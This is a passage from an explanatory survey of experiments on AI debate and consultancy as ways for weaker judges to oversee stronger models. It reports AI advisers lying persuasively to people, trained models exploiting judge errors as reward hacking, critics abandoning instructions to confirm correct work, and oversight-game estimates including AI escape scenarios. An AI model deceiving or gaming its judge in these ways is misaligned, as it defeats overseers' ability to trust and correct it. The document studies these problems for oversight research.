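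So debate led by ten points with these AI debaters, the same lead that Michael and colleagues had found with people. If we take the earlier GPT-4 result at face value, switching from one version of GPT-4 to another changed debate's lead by 12 points, as much as switching from GPT-4 to people. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different judges and somewhat different rules. Still, the 2023 result seems to reflect how one model performed when its users had not pushed it very hard, rather than a general difference between people and AI. Michael and colleagues had raised this possibility themselves.

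The result also narrows down why the 2022 debates failed. Khan and colleagues fixed the length at three rounds, and judges who could not ask questions were just as accurate as those who could, so debate can work without open-ended length or questions from the judge. The hidden story is therefore the most likely explanation, although skilled AI debaters may have needed less help from the judge than hired writers did.

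Khan and colleagues also addressed the objection that two kinds of debater are too few to show a trend. They created 20 debaters by combining four language models with different ways of improving their arguments, and measured how persuasive each one was by how often it won. The judges here were also AI models. When copies of the same debater argued against each other, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. But in consultancy, more persuasive advisers led to less accurate ones. Michael and colleagues had predicted this pattern.

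Khan and colleagues think the decline in consultancy is related to honesty training. Their models were already good at defending right answers and poor at defending wrong ones, so selecting the most persuasive arguments mainly improved the lies. This suggests that honesty training had a rather shallow effect on GPT-4, since choosing among a model's own drafts could undo some of it. In debate, the honest side gained more from the same selection than the dishonest side. In the toy model's terms, rebuttals improved enough to outweigh any improvement in lies and false attacks.

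Part of the decline in the AI judge's accuracy under consultancy follows from how easily it was persuaded. In the retrospective talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the researchers from the 2023 experiment said that the judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. When half the consultants are lying, such a judge can be right at most 60% of the time, even if all its rejections are correct. Its actual accuracy with the best-of-16 consultants was 54%. As a consultant's success rate approaches 100%, the judge's accuracy has to approach 50%, whatever the quality of the arguments. The human judges, who were right 78% of the time, were much harder to fool.

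The rise in debate does not have this problem, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found the same rise with a better-calibrated judge. But the trend covers only models that existed in early 2024, debating short stories with genuine quotations marked as such. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right. They also doubt whether results from models that tend towards honesty would carry over to deceptive ones.

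### AI advisers after GPT-4

AI systems can now deceive people more effectively than human persuaders can. In the quiz experiments of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, already outdid people who were paid to persuade. Quiz takers followed its advice 88.6% of the time when it steered them towards the right answer and 45.7% of the time when it steered them towards the wrong one. For human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%.

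This is close to consultancy, so we can calculate the implied judge accuracy. If half the advisers are honest, quiz takers would be right about 71% of the time with Claude and 75% with people. Replacing people with an AI made judges less accurate here because the AI's advantage over people was much larger when it was lying. In 2023, the same change had seemed to make judges more accurate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also been through honesty training, which evidently does not prevent a model from lying effectively when instructed to.

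Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found an even larger gap in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Their participants answered questions on physics, probability and logic, discussed some of them with an adviser, and could then change their answers. They followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. In one experiment, where participants never learned which answers were right, the AI persuaded them about nine times in ten on the questions they had felt least sure about. It did so no more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so a judge in that position is correct about half the time.

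Being right helped the AI when participants started out confident, presumably because they knew enough to notice a mistake in its argument. Judges who have not read the story are more like the unsure participants, which counts against consultancy. However, these judges can insist on genuine quotations, a protection the participants lacked.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, in text conversations about British policy. The AI systems shifted people's opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for hours. After further coaching, the debaters were as persuasive as an AI limited to human message length and writing speed. The students in the 2023 experiment stood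 in for an AI more skilled than GPT-4, but on this kind of task even elite debaters are now less persuasive than AI.

These policy questions had no correct answers, so a larger shift in opinion does not mean the judge was less accurate. More importantly, none of the three experiments gave the listener a second adviser who argued the opposite. They show that AI systems have become better than people at making a case unopposed, which counts against consultancy, but they provide little evidence about debate because they did not measure how well the systems expose a lie or discredit a true answer. The 2026 experiment with two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 did include an opponent, and debate helped its human judges while consultancy did not. But all its debaters were AI, so it can't show whether the ranking would differ with human debaters on the same questions.

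## How the judge's ability changes which structure wins

An honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument and still lose if the judge doesn't recognize it as a flaw. The chance of a successful rebuttal, r in the toy model, is therefore the chance that the debater finds the flaw multiplied by the chance that the judge follows the explanation. Suppose the human-like debaters find the flaw 90% of the time. If the judge follows 78% of their explanations, r is 70% and debate beats consultancy by 84% to 75%, as before. If the judge follows only 20%, r drops to 18% and debate falls to 64%.

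The same debaters can produce either ranking, depending on the judge. If nothing else changes, consultancy wins whenever the judge follows fewer than about 53% of good refutations. But a weaker judge would probably also be easier to fool in consultancy, so the ranking may not reverse.

### Hidden texts and harder questions

How much the judge has to understand depends on the kind of gap between judge and debaters. With an information gap, the judge mainly needs to see the right passage. The judge in "The Cool War" had little evidence before seeing the line about the stolen invoice, but anyone can understand that line. With an ability gap, as in the ice cube example, the judge has the whole question but still can't tell which answer follows. With no line to quote, the honest debater has to break the reasoning into steps that the judge can check correctly.

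Kenton and colleagues used GPQA, a set of very difficult biology, chemistry and physics questions, for both kinds of test. In one version, the debaters and the judge saw only the question and two possible answers. In the other, the debaters could also read and quote from an expert's explanation of the right answer, which was hidden from the judge. The second version mostly tests whether debate can pass on an existing explanation, and people supervising an AI more capable than any expert would not have one.

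Hidden texts may also make arguing look more useful than it is. Kenton and colleagues point out that in Khan and colleagues' experiment, verified quotations alone helped the judge more than quotations with arguments. They doubt that supervisors of advanced AI could rely on software that confirms the key evidence.

This difference matters when comparing people with AI. Hidden texts are convenient for experiments with human debaters because any careful reader can play the expert, and the clearest success with human debaters, by Michael and colleagues, used them. If debate does worse when AI systems argue about mathematics, the cause could be the change of debaters, the different kind of gap between debaters and judge, or both.

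### Debate with nothing hidden

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested both kinds of gap on nine sets of questions. Gemini Pro 1.5, which Google has since replaced, did all the arguing in the main experiments. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. Three sets of questions came with a text that the judge could not see. In another five, the judge had the same information as the arguing model. These five covered academic subjects, school mathematics, logic, common misconceptions and the difficult science questions. The ninth set combined text and images, and only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge it.

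Debate beat standard consultancy on all three types of task. But standard consultancy is a weak baseline, so a harder test is whether debate beats a judge who answers alone.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, text hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = .037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = .1) |
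| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

In the right-hand column, whether debate beats answering alone depends on the judge, since the debaters and questions were the same throughout. GPT-3.5 did better with debate than when answering alone, but a weaker judge and a stronger one both did worse. The GPT-3.5 result could easily be chance, because it rests on one p-value of .037 among many comparisons. The reversal is only between debate and no help, and debate stayed ahead of standard consultancy.

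Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma was too weak to learn much from a debate, while Gemini Pro 1.5 had little to learn from debaters that were copies of itself. When the text was hidden from the judges, even Gemini Pro 1.5 needed the debaters. But every judge did better still when it could read the text, so the judges' main disadvantage was not having it.

Some mistakes came from the judge's own reasoning. The researchers read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly, half about logic and half about common misconceptions. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge had made a logical error, and the honest debater had often already pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument. A more skilled honest debater would have made little difference in those debates. In six of the 12 misconception debates, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had chosen the reading that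 suited its answer.

Training might fix part of this. Developers usually train and test models on answering questions directly, so models may be unfamiliar with judging debates. Kenton and colleagues propose training models as judges, which would show whether debate failed because the judge lacked ability or because it lacked practice.

The kind of gap also affected how much the debaters mattered. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts when the text was hidden from the judge. When nothing was hidden, accuracy changed little from one debater to another, perhaps because the judge could rely on its own knowledge. On such tasks, changing the debaters is less likely to change the ranking of the structures, at least when the judge is nearly as capable as the debaters.

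The comparison between debate and consultancy changed when the adviser could choose which answer to argue for. The adviser, Gemini Pro 1.5, chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden text and 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden. Judges tended to accept its choice in open consultancy. They accepted the first debater's choice less often in the matching form of debate, where a second debater had to argue for the answer the first had rejected. Open consultancy produced more accurate verdicts than debate when the text was hidden. When nothing was hidden, it was more accurate with the weaker judges and about as accurate as debate with the strongest.

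However, debate judges were much better at noticing when the first debater had chosen wrongly, which can matter more than a few points of accuracy. If an adviser is right 84% of the time, a judge who accepts every answer also scores 84%, but the adviser learns nothing because right and wrong answers are rewarded equally. A debate judge who accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones scores only 77%, but rewards the adviser more often for being right. In this example, debate would be more useful for training, even though open consultancy would be more accurate.

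### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues removed both hidden texts and assigned answers. In their proposer-critic debates, a model wrote a program or solved a visual puzzle, a copy of the model agreed or disagreed with its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. They used 976 programming contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test that requires working out the rule behind a set of grids and applying it. They compared these debates with open consultancy.

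They scored the judges by macro-F1, because plain accuracy flatters a judge who approves everything. F1 combines precision, the share of the judge's verdicts of a given kind that are correct, with recall, the share of answers of that kind that the judge identifies:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for right answers and the F1 for wrong answers. Suppose 74 of 100 programs are right. A judge who approves all of them has an accuracy of 74%, but the F1 for wrong answers is zero and the macro-F1 is only 43%. A judge who rejects 13 of the 26 wrong programs and 5 of the right ones has an accuracy of 82% and a macro-F1 of 74%. The second judge's accuracy is eight points higher, but the macro-F1 is 31 points higher, so a lead in macro-F1 can't be compared with the ten-point lead in accuracy from the human debates.

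The table shows results for the five pairs of models. "Solves" is how often a model finds the answer on its own. "Checks" is how often the judge verified something for itself before reaching a correct verdict, according to a review of the transcripts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves | Judge solves | Debate's lead in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checks in consultancy | Judge checks in debate |
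|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

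Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings and had no detectable effect in the last two, where the experiment could have detected an advantage of about three to five points. In the first three, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected right answers about as often as before. Approving wrong answers is the more important error to reduce in training because it rewards bad work.

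Debate helped with Qwen3.5-122B, which solved about nine percentage points more problems than its judge, but not with Qwen3.5-35B, which had a larger lead of 13 points over its judge. So debate didn't work because of a large difference in problem-solving ability.

Elasky and colleagues propose instead that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was slightly worse at this than the judge was when judging from the answer alone. In the pairing with Qwen3-4B, the critic was only 0.7 points better, so neither judge had much to gain from the critic's opinion.

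They also checked claims less often. If a critic says that a program fails on a particular input, a careful judge works through that input. The gpt-oss judge was more likely to treat the criticism as testimony and summarize what each side had said. Its rate of checking fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate. Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 67% to 53%, which is within the margin of error. But when Qwen3-4B saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement, its rate was 25%, compared with 61% when it saw the answer alone.

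Elasky and colleagues call this a well-supported hypothesis, not a law, because they have only five pairings. Both conditions held in the same three pairings and failed in the other two, so the results can't show whether either condition alone would be enough. The judges in the successful pairings also ended up within three points of the critic's macro-F1, which would happen if they had simply copied its opinion. The transcript review suggests that they checked it. Whether judges check or copy would matter much more if the critic were trying to mislead them.

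A further test changed only the judge. The researchers gave the finished transcripts from the first pairing to Qwen3.5-122B, the same model that had done the arguing. Macro-F1 rose from 69.2% to 80.5% in consultancy, but only from 83.3% to 83.7% in debate. Debate still led, but its lead shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the stronger judge could find most of the mistakes without a critic. This is strong evidence that the size of the lead depends on the judge, since the transcripts were identical.

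The instructions to the judge mattered too. The researchers had originally told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example of its own. When they removed these instructions, the original judge did better in consultancy and debate's lead fell to 7.3 points. With the stronger judge and the simpler prompt together, the lead was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant (p = .12).

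The judge did better without being told to check, possibly because its checks introduced errors. In some debates where both sides correctly agreed that a program worked, the original judge had rejected it because of a counterexample that it had made up, sometimes with arithmetic mistakes. Kenton and colleagues found something similar in 2024, when asking judges to reason step by step before the verdict either made no difference or lowered accuracy. Checking helps a judge who can do it reliably, but other judges may do better by listening to the debaters. However, the simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores.

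The critic's opening statement was enough for the full benefit. In the three successful pairings, removing all later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant loss when they cut debates from three rounds to one, although extra rounds may still be useful in training. Giving the judge more to read does not alone explain the benefit. On the programming problems, adding a second adviser that defended its own answer did not significantly help the stronger Qwen judge and made the weaker one less reliable.

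An apparent failure of debate can also come from a faulty answer key. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, judges who had seen a debate approved 90% of the programs marked wrong, compared with 30% when they saw the answer alone. Elasky and colleagues attribute this to errors in the tasks. One task asked for a series covering all the days in a range, including the first and last. For 1 to 10 January, that is ten days, but the official test accepted only nine. Debaters wrote programs that gave ten, the judge approved them, and the approvals were scored as mistakes. An automated review found at least one problem in 57% of the tasks, so this experiment provides little evidence about which structure is better.

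### The same debaters before people and models

All the judges in those experiments were models. Carro and colleagues had both people and models judge the same Claude Opus 4.5 debaters, so their study is the most direct evidence on whether one kind of judge can replace the other. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States had restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, and the false one was that it had only funded research and then given up because such flights were not viable. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose an answer before and after the debate, so the researchers could see who changed their mind.

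This is an ability gap, because nobody had a text hidden from the judge. But for someone who has never heard of Concorde, it works much like an information gap, since the honest debater can supply the missing fact. A language model has probably read about Concorde. Carro and colleagues think much of the difference between people and models may arise because debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief.

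The counts in the table follow from their published percentages.

| Judge and structure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |
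| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% | 7 of 30 (23%) | 22 of 162 (14%) |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |

People gained 16 points from debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 lost six. Both abandoned right answers at almost exactly the same rate. The results differed because Sonnet had far more right answers to abandon and far fewer wrong ones to correct.

We can estimate how much of the contrast comes from these starting points. If a judge starts with accuracy s, corrects a share c of the wrong answers and abandons a share b of the right ones, accuracy changes by

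(1 − s)c − sb.

Debate therefore helps only if s is below c/(c + b). That threshold is about 77% for the people in this experiment, 63% for Sonnet and 97% for GPT-5.2. If people had started at Sonnet's 85.3% and changed their minds at the same rates, they would have lost about four points. If Sonnet had started at 41.3%, it would have gained about six. By this calculation, the different starting points account for between half and nine tenths of the difference in debate's effect on people and Sonnet.

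This estimate is rough because the rates come from small samples and would change if the judges knew more. Someone who knows the subject well enough to be right 85% of the time would presumably be harder to talk out of a right answer. Still, a headline such as "debate helps people and harms Sonnet" mostly reflects how much the people and Sonnet each knew beforehand.

Sonnet and GPT-5.2 began at almost the same level, so their starting points can't explain the difference between them. GPT-5.2 was the better judge of these debates because it corrected more of its mistakes and kept nearly all its right answers. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed little change. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 92.9% to 96.0%, which could be chance.

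To bring the models closer to the human starting point, Carro and colleagues told each one to hold a true or a false general belief, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Averaged over both beliefs, the models began at 50% to 54%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten points from debate and GPT-4o gained seven, while Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed. So a low starting point was enough for some models to benefit from debate but not for others.

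However, telling a model to believe something is a poor substitute for the model believing it. The prompt asked the models to answer from an assigned point of view but revise it if they heard strong reasons, and the researchers acknowledge that these instructions may have conflicted. After reading debates, GPT-5.2 went from 16.7% to 5.6% when assigned a false belief, and from 86.4% to 99.5% when assigned a true one. It may have used the debate to work out which answer matched its assigned point of view.

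The human results have a weakness too, because the 92 people in the debate group started well below 50%, which left unusual room for improvement. Two other groups also read a debate and gave a verdict before discussing it with anyone. Across all three groups, 324 people went from 48.5% to 58.6%. This ten-point gain is smaller than the debate group's 16 but much more reliable, since a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments.

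Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain, because only 80 people took part in consultancy. When all three debate groups are included, the change in accuracy was about 13 points better with debate than with consultancy (95% confidence interval −3 to 28). In consultancy, people abandoned right answers about as often as they corrected wrong ones, as if the adviser's honesty made no difference. Their average confidence still rose from 57% to 73%, more than in debate.

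Both people and Claude Sonnet 4 judged better after debate than after consultancy, though Sonnet's margin was small and could easily be chance. Debate also helped people compared with judging alone, but Sonnet seems to have done better alone. A researcher who used Sonnet as a cheap substitute for human judges might therefore have rejected a structure that works for people.

Smaller models had a more basic problem, which was that they responded to the order of the arguments at least as much as to their content. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after it read debates. It was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true answer came first and 27.3% when it came second. For Llama 3.1 8B, from Meta, the figures were 83.3% and 42.4%. Because order mattered so much, we can learn little from the result about how debate would work for a person.

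Judges, like debaters, are better at some skills than others. Gemma knew much more than the 92 people in the debate group before the debates, but was less accurate than they were afterwards. Knowing the subject and weighing two arguments are separate skills, so a model chosen to stand in for a person because it is "weaker than the debater" may know more than that person but be worse at weighing arguments.

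### How large a gap debate can bridge

Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap between debater and judge is moderate. A judge as strong as the debaters gains little from them, and one that is far weaker can't follow their arguments. The four judges in the 2024 experiment fit this idea, as does the stronger Qwen judge, which needed the critic much less. The human judges fit it less well, since they were presumably furthest behind Claude Opus 4.5 in general ability and still benefited. The relevant gap may be in the ability to follow the particular argument, which a general ranking of models doesn't measure.

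Engels and colleagues estimated how often a weaker model could successfully oversee one whose general ability was 400 Elo points higher. They took the Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. At a gap of 400 points, the stronger model would win about ten votes out of eleven. The oversight could go through a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing the next. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for their other three games: Mafia, the backdoor game and one in which a monitor tries to stop a simulated AI from escaping.

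Debate's higher figure mostly reflects how often guessing succeeds. A judge who tosses a coin is right half the time in a debate with two possible answers, whereas a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins. An estimate of 51.7% therefore means that the judge can barely tell who is right at this gap, and the estimate approaches 50% as the gap grows. These figures are projections based on straight lines fitted to existing models.

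In the debates themselves, more capable judges did better on hidden stories, logic and misconceptions, but not on a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. Engels and colleagues had expected the debaters' flat rating because debaters argue against each other, so both sides could become much more skilful without the rating changing.

Engels and colleagues did not test consultancy, but simple arithmetic suggests how it would compare with debate at very large gaps. A judge who can no longer tell good arguments from bad would score 50% in both debate and standard consultancy. The difference between them would disappear but not reverse, unless debaters learned to mislead the judge systematically and pushed accuracy below 50%. In open consultancy, the same judge could accept every answer and be right as often as the adviser. Open consultancy would then have the highest accuracy of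 the three, although the judge would no longer be overseeing anything.

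## What debaters learn when trained to win

Debaters can learn to mislead a judge systematically if training keeps rewarding them for it. Most of the debaters so far had no training in debate, though some chose the most persuasive of several drafts. The 2018 proposal was to train models through debate, which puts them under a pressure that no human debater experiences. The 2023 experiment with New York University's debaters produced 413 sessions, while even a small training run of 100 steps, with 512 debates per step, produces more than 50,000. Each step makes the model a little more likely to argue in ways that won earlier debates.

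Training can therefore turn a rare habit into a common one. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's arguments misleads the judge in a way that always wins, while its other arguments win 70% of the time. An experiment with 413 of the model's arguments would miss the habit about two times in three. Now suppose each round of training multiplies the odds of the habit by its win rate divided by the win rate of the other arguments. The odds then grow by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, per round, and the habit appears in more than half of all arguments after about 20 rounds. Real training algorithms use more complicated formulas, but they also reinforce arguments that win.

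Judge exploitation is a form of reward hacking in which a model wins approval through the judge's errors instead of through better answers. Training can reinforce this only if the model happens to trigger an error and the judge then rewards it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that the product of the rates of these two events predicts which error a model will exploit first.

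### From a verdict to an update

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model through proposer-critic debate. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge replaces the human raters of RLHF. Several of the researchers had also worked on the 2024 experiments with weaker judges.

In one round of training on the ice cube question, the model would first act as proposer and write a solution that ends with "the level stays the same". The same model, with different instructions, would then act as critic and attack the solution. A weaker model would read the question, the solution and the criticism, and vote eight times on whether the final answer is right. If six votes favoured the proposer, its reward would be 6/8 = 0.75 and the critic's would be 0.25. Apart from penalties for breaking rules on format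 and length, the two rewards always add up to 1, so each side can gain only at the other's expense.

To find out which arguments work, the researchers generate several versions of the same turn and continue the debate from each one to a verdict. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the more successful versions. The same model plays both proposer and critic, so its opponent improves as it does. This method, called self-play, has also been used to train programs to play Go.

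In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that once the model is in use, they would keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the critic and any later turns. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as this leads the proposer to answer correctly. The main measure of success is therefore how often the trained model answers correctly, whereas the experiments with human debaters measured how often the judge did.

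### Early success with hidden stories

The first training experiment to show a clear benefit still measured judge accuracy. An attempt at Anthropic in 2023 had not increased it significantly. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a second attempt, with the same kind of science-fiction stories that Michael and colleagues had used. The debaters, copies of Meta's small open model Llama 3 8B, could read the story. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts, partly because the original model agreed with a single adviser 72% of the time.

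Training raised the debaters' success rate from 31% to 67% against a range of earlier and later versions. When copies of the fully trained debater argued against each other, the judge was four percentage points more accurate than with the debater from before this training. In consultancy, training raised how often the judge believed the consultant from 36% to 50%, but did not make the judge more accurate.

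The two kinds of training also taught different habits. After training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story and consultants quoted 70% fewer, though the consultants' change was barely statistically significant. The researchers then had GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training, judge the arguments. Debaters' success with GPT-4o correlated almost perfectly with their success with the original judge (0.98), while the correlation for consultants was 0.51. Debate had apparently taught arguments that many judges would find convincing, while consultancy had taught some that worked mainly on the original judge.

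However, exposing the opponent's mistakes seems to have contributed little. The researchers compared debate with three forms of consultancy, averaging the results over all stages of training.

| What the judge sees | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, in separate sessions whose scores are averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants, side by side | 75% |
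| Two debaters who can reply to each other | 77% |

Debate scored nine points higher than a single consultant, and seven of those points could be gained without either side hearing the other. One-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, were as accurate as two-turn debates. So debate still had an advantage after training, but mostly because the judge saw the evidence for both answers. That advantage might not exist on a hard mathematics problem, where the judge can already see everything.

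### Mathematics with a weaker judge

The mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues had no hidden text. They trained a model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout and could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

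The researchers compared debate with a single-player condition, in which one model gave its solution to the judge without any criticism. This is close to open consultancy because the model chooses its own answer, but it makes only one speech. They also trained a model directly on the true answers to estimate what it could achieve with a perfect judge. In the debate and single-player conditions, they used the true answers only to measure the results.

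Accuracy on problems outside the training set peaked at 72.6% for the single player, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for the model trained on true answers. Debate therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the accuracy lost by relying on the weaker judge.

The 45% is a rough figure because the researchers trained only one model on the true answers. The figure would have been 57% if that model had peaked one point lower and 37% if it had peaked one point higher. The two-point lead over the single player comes from four debate runs and three single-player runs. The researchers calculate a 99.87% chance that debate's peak was higher, but they acknowledge that this is too high because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

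After the peak, the single player's accuracy fell while its reward from the judge kept rising. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. This difference matters more than the two points, because developers who train a model on a task without known answers cannot see when accuracy peaks and so cannot stop there.

The judge's own performance shows why the two diverged. The researchers measured it with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if every verdict is correct and 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth. Write TP for right answers that the judge accepts, FN for right answers it rejects, FP for wrong answers it accepts and TN for wrong answers it rejects. Then

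MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN)/√((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 70 of the right answers and 10 of the 25 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 85% and its MCC is 0.58. If the model then learns to exploit the judge, and the judge accepts 74 right answers and 23 wrong ones, accuracy drops only to 76%, but the MCC drops to 0.17 because the judge barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

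In the experiment, the judge's MCC declined steadily with the single player but stayed stable for much longer with debate. One form of exploitation appeared in about 90% of the single player's answers by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, even though the judge never changed. Solutions from late in debate training did not show the same exploitation, although they still contained shortcuts.

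### Rewards override instructions

Human debaters usually keep to the role an experimenter gives them, but the trained model did what its rewards favoured. In most runs, the instructions told the critic to confirm a solution if it was correct. The critic often did so early in training, but rarely by the end. Prompting the critic to make the strongest case against every solution led to the same behaviour.

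The same pressure can also correct bad behaviour. In another test, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give wrong but convincing answers. Accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to a similar peak as before, with or without a critic. The researchers think solving the problem was an easier way to win than lying about it. They call this a relatively mild test because training may override a prompt instruction much more easily than deceptive behaviour a model has already learned.

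GPT-4's clumsy lies helped judges in the 2023 consultancies, but they are a poor guide to how well trained models will lie. Training on the judge's approval rewards convincing lies more than clumsy ones. It won't necessarily make every model a good liar, and when a model may choose its own answer, training could also make it right more often, as it did at first in the mathematics experiment.

### A rebuttal that helps only a weaker judge

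Kenton and colleagues also tested a longer debate in which the proposer could answer the critic before the verdict. In preliminary experiments with the standard judge, this did no better than a single criticism. The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its reasoning before the verdict and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words. With this weaker judge, debate with a rebuttal did best, debate without one came second and the single player came last, on both judge performance and answer accuracy.

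The rebuttal made up for much of the judge's weakness, bringing its accuracy close to that of the standard judge with a single criticism. The weakened judge's MCC started lower but declined at about the same rate, so the researchers suggested that the speed of the decline may matter more than the starting level.

The rebuttal helped the weaker judge and made no detectable difference to the stronger one, so this is not a ranking reversal. Including the rebuttal would have been reasonable for both judges, setting aside the resources an extra turn uses. But researchers who tested only the stronger judge could have dropped a turn that the weaker one needed. They could have made the same mistake by testing only before training, since Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added nothing at that stage.

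One possible explanation is that rebuttals become useful when critics learn to attack correct answers. An untrained critic that often concedes leaves the proposer little to rebut. With the weakened judge and no rebuttal, the trained critic relied mainly on bluffing, and the judge was easily swayed. In the toy model, this corresponds to a higher value of a, the chance that a false attack succeeds. A rebuttal lets the proposer try to lower it.

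The transcripts only partly support that explanation. When the proposer could reply, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, but the replies relied more on persuasive language than the researchers had hoped. They call the result a tentative sign that extra turns help.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

These debate results all depended on limiting the length of the critic's speech. In preliminary experiments without a limit, criticisms grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, enforced through instructions and a reward penalty, prevented this. Training and peak accuracy were similar at all three lengths, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

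A critic that always wins makes training useless, because the proposer gets the same reward for right and wrong answers. The critic has an advantage because it can adapt its attack to a solution it has seen, while the proposer has to prepare for any possible attack. Brown-Cohen and Kenton partly welcome this advantage because it forces the proposer to write a very convincing solution. The 150-word limit stops the critic from overwhelming the judge, but it may also stop the critic from exposing a subtle error, since some mistakes take more words to explain.

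The word limit seems minor with people but can become decisive under training. Michael and colleagues limited human speeches too, but mainly to keep debate and consultancy comparable. An experiment with people might find that longer speeches help, because honest debaters use the space to explain more. If designers then removed the limit for a trained AI, they could end up with a critic that wins regardless of the truth. Nobody has tested longer speeches with both people and trained AIs on the same questions, so this reversal is plausible but hasn't been demonstrated.

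A separate test suggests that convincing the judge was harder for the critic than finding the truth. Kenton and colleagues trained the critic on fixed solutions, using the true answers to set its reward. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from or too hard to change. In either case, a more capable critic alone would not solve the problem.

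### Better answers from a failing judge

Kenton and colleagues compare their experiment with another from 2026 that also trained models on mathematics through proposer-critic debate. Its results seem at first to contradict theirs because judge exploitation grew during training. The critic learned to reject everything, and the judge turned down more and more correct solutions. Yet the proposer's accuracy kept rising. With the weaker of two judges, the proposer ended up more accurate than a single player but less accurate than a model trained on the true answers.

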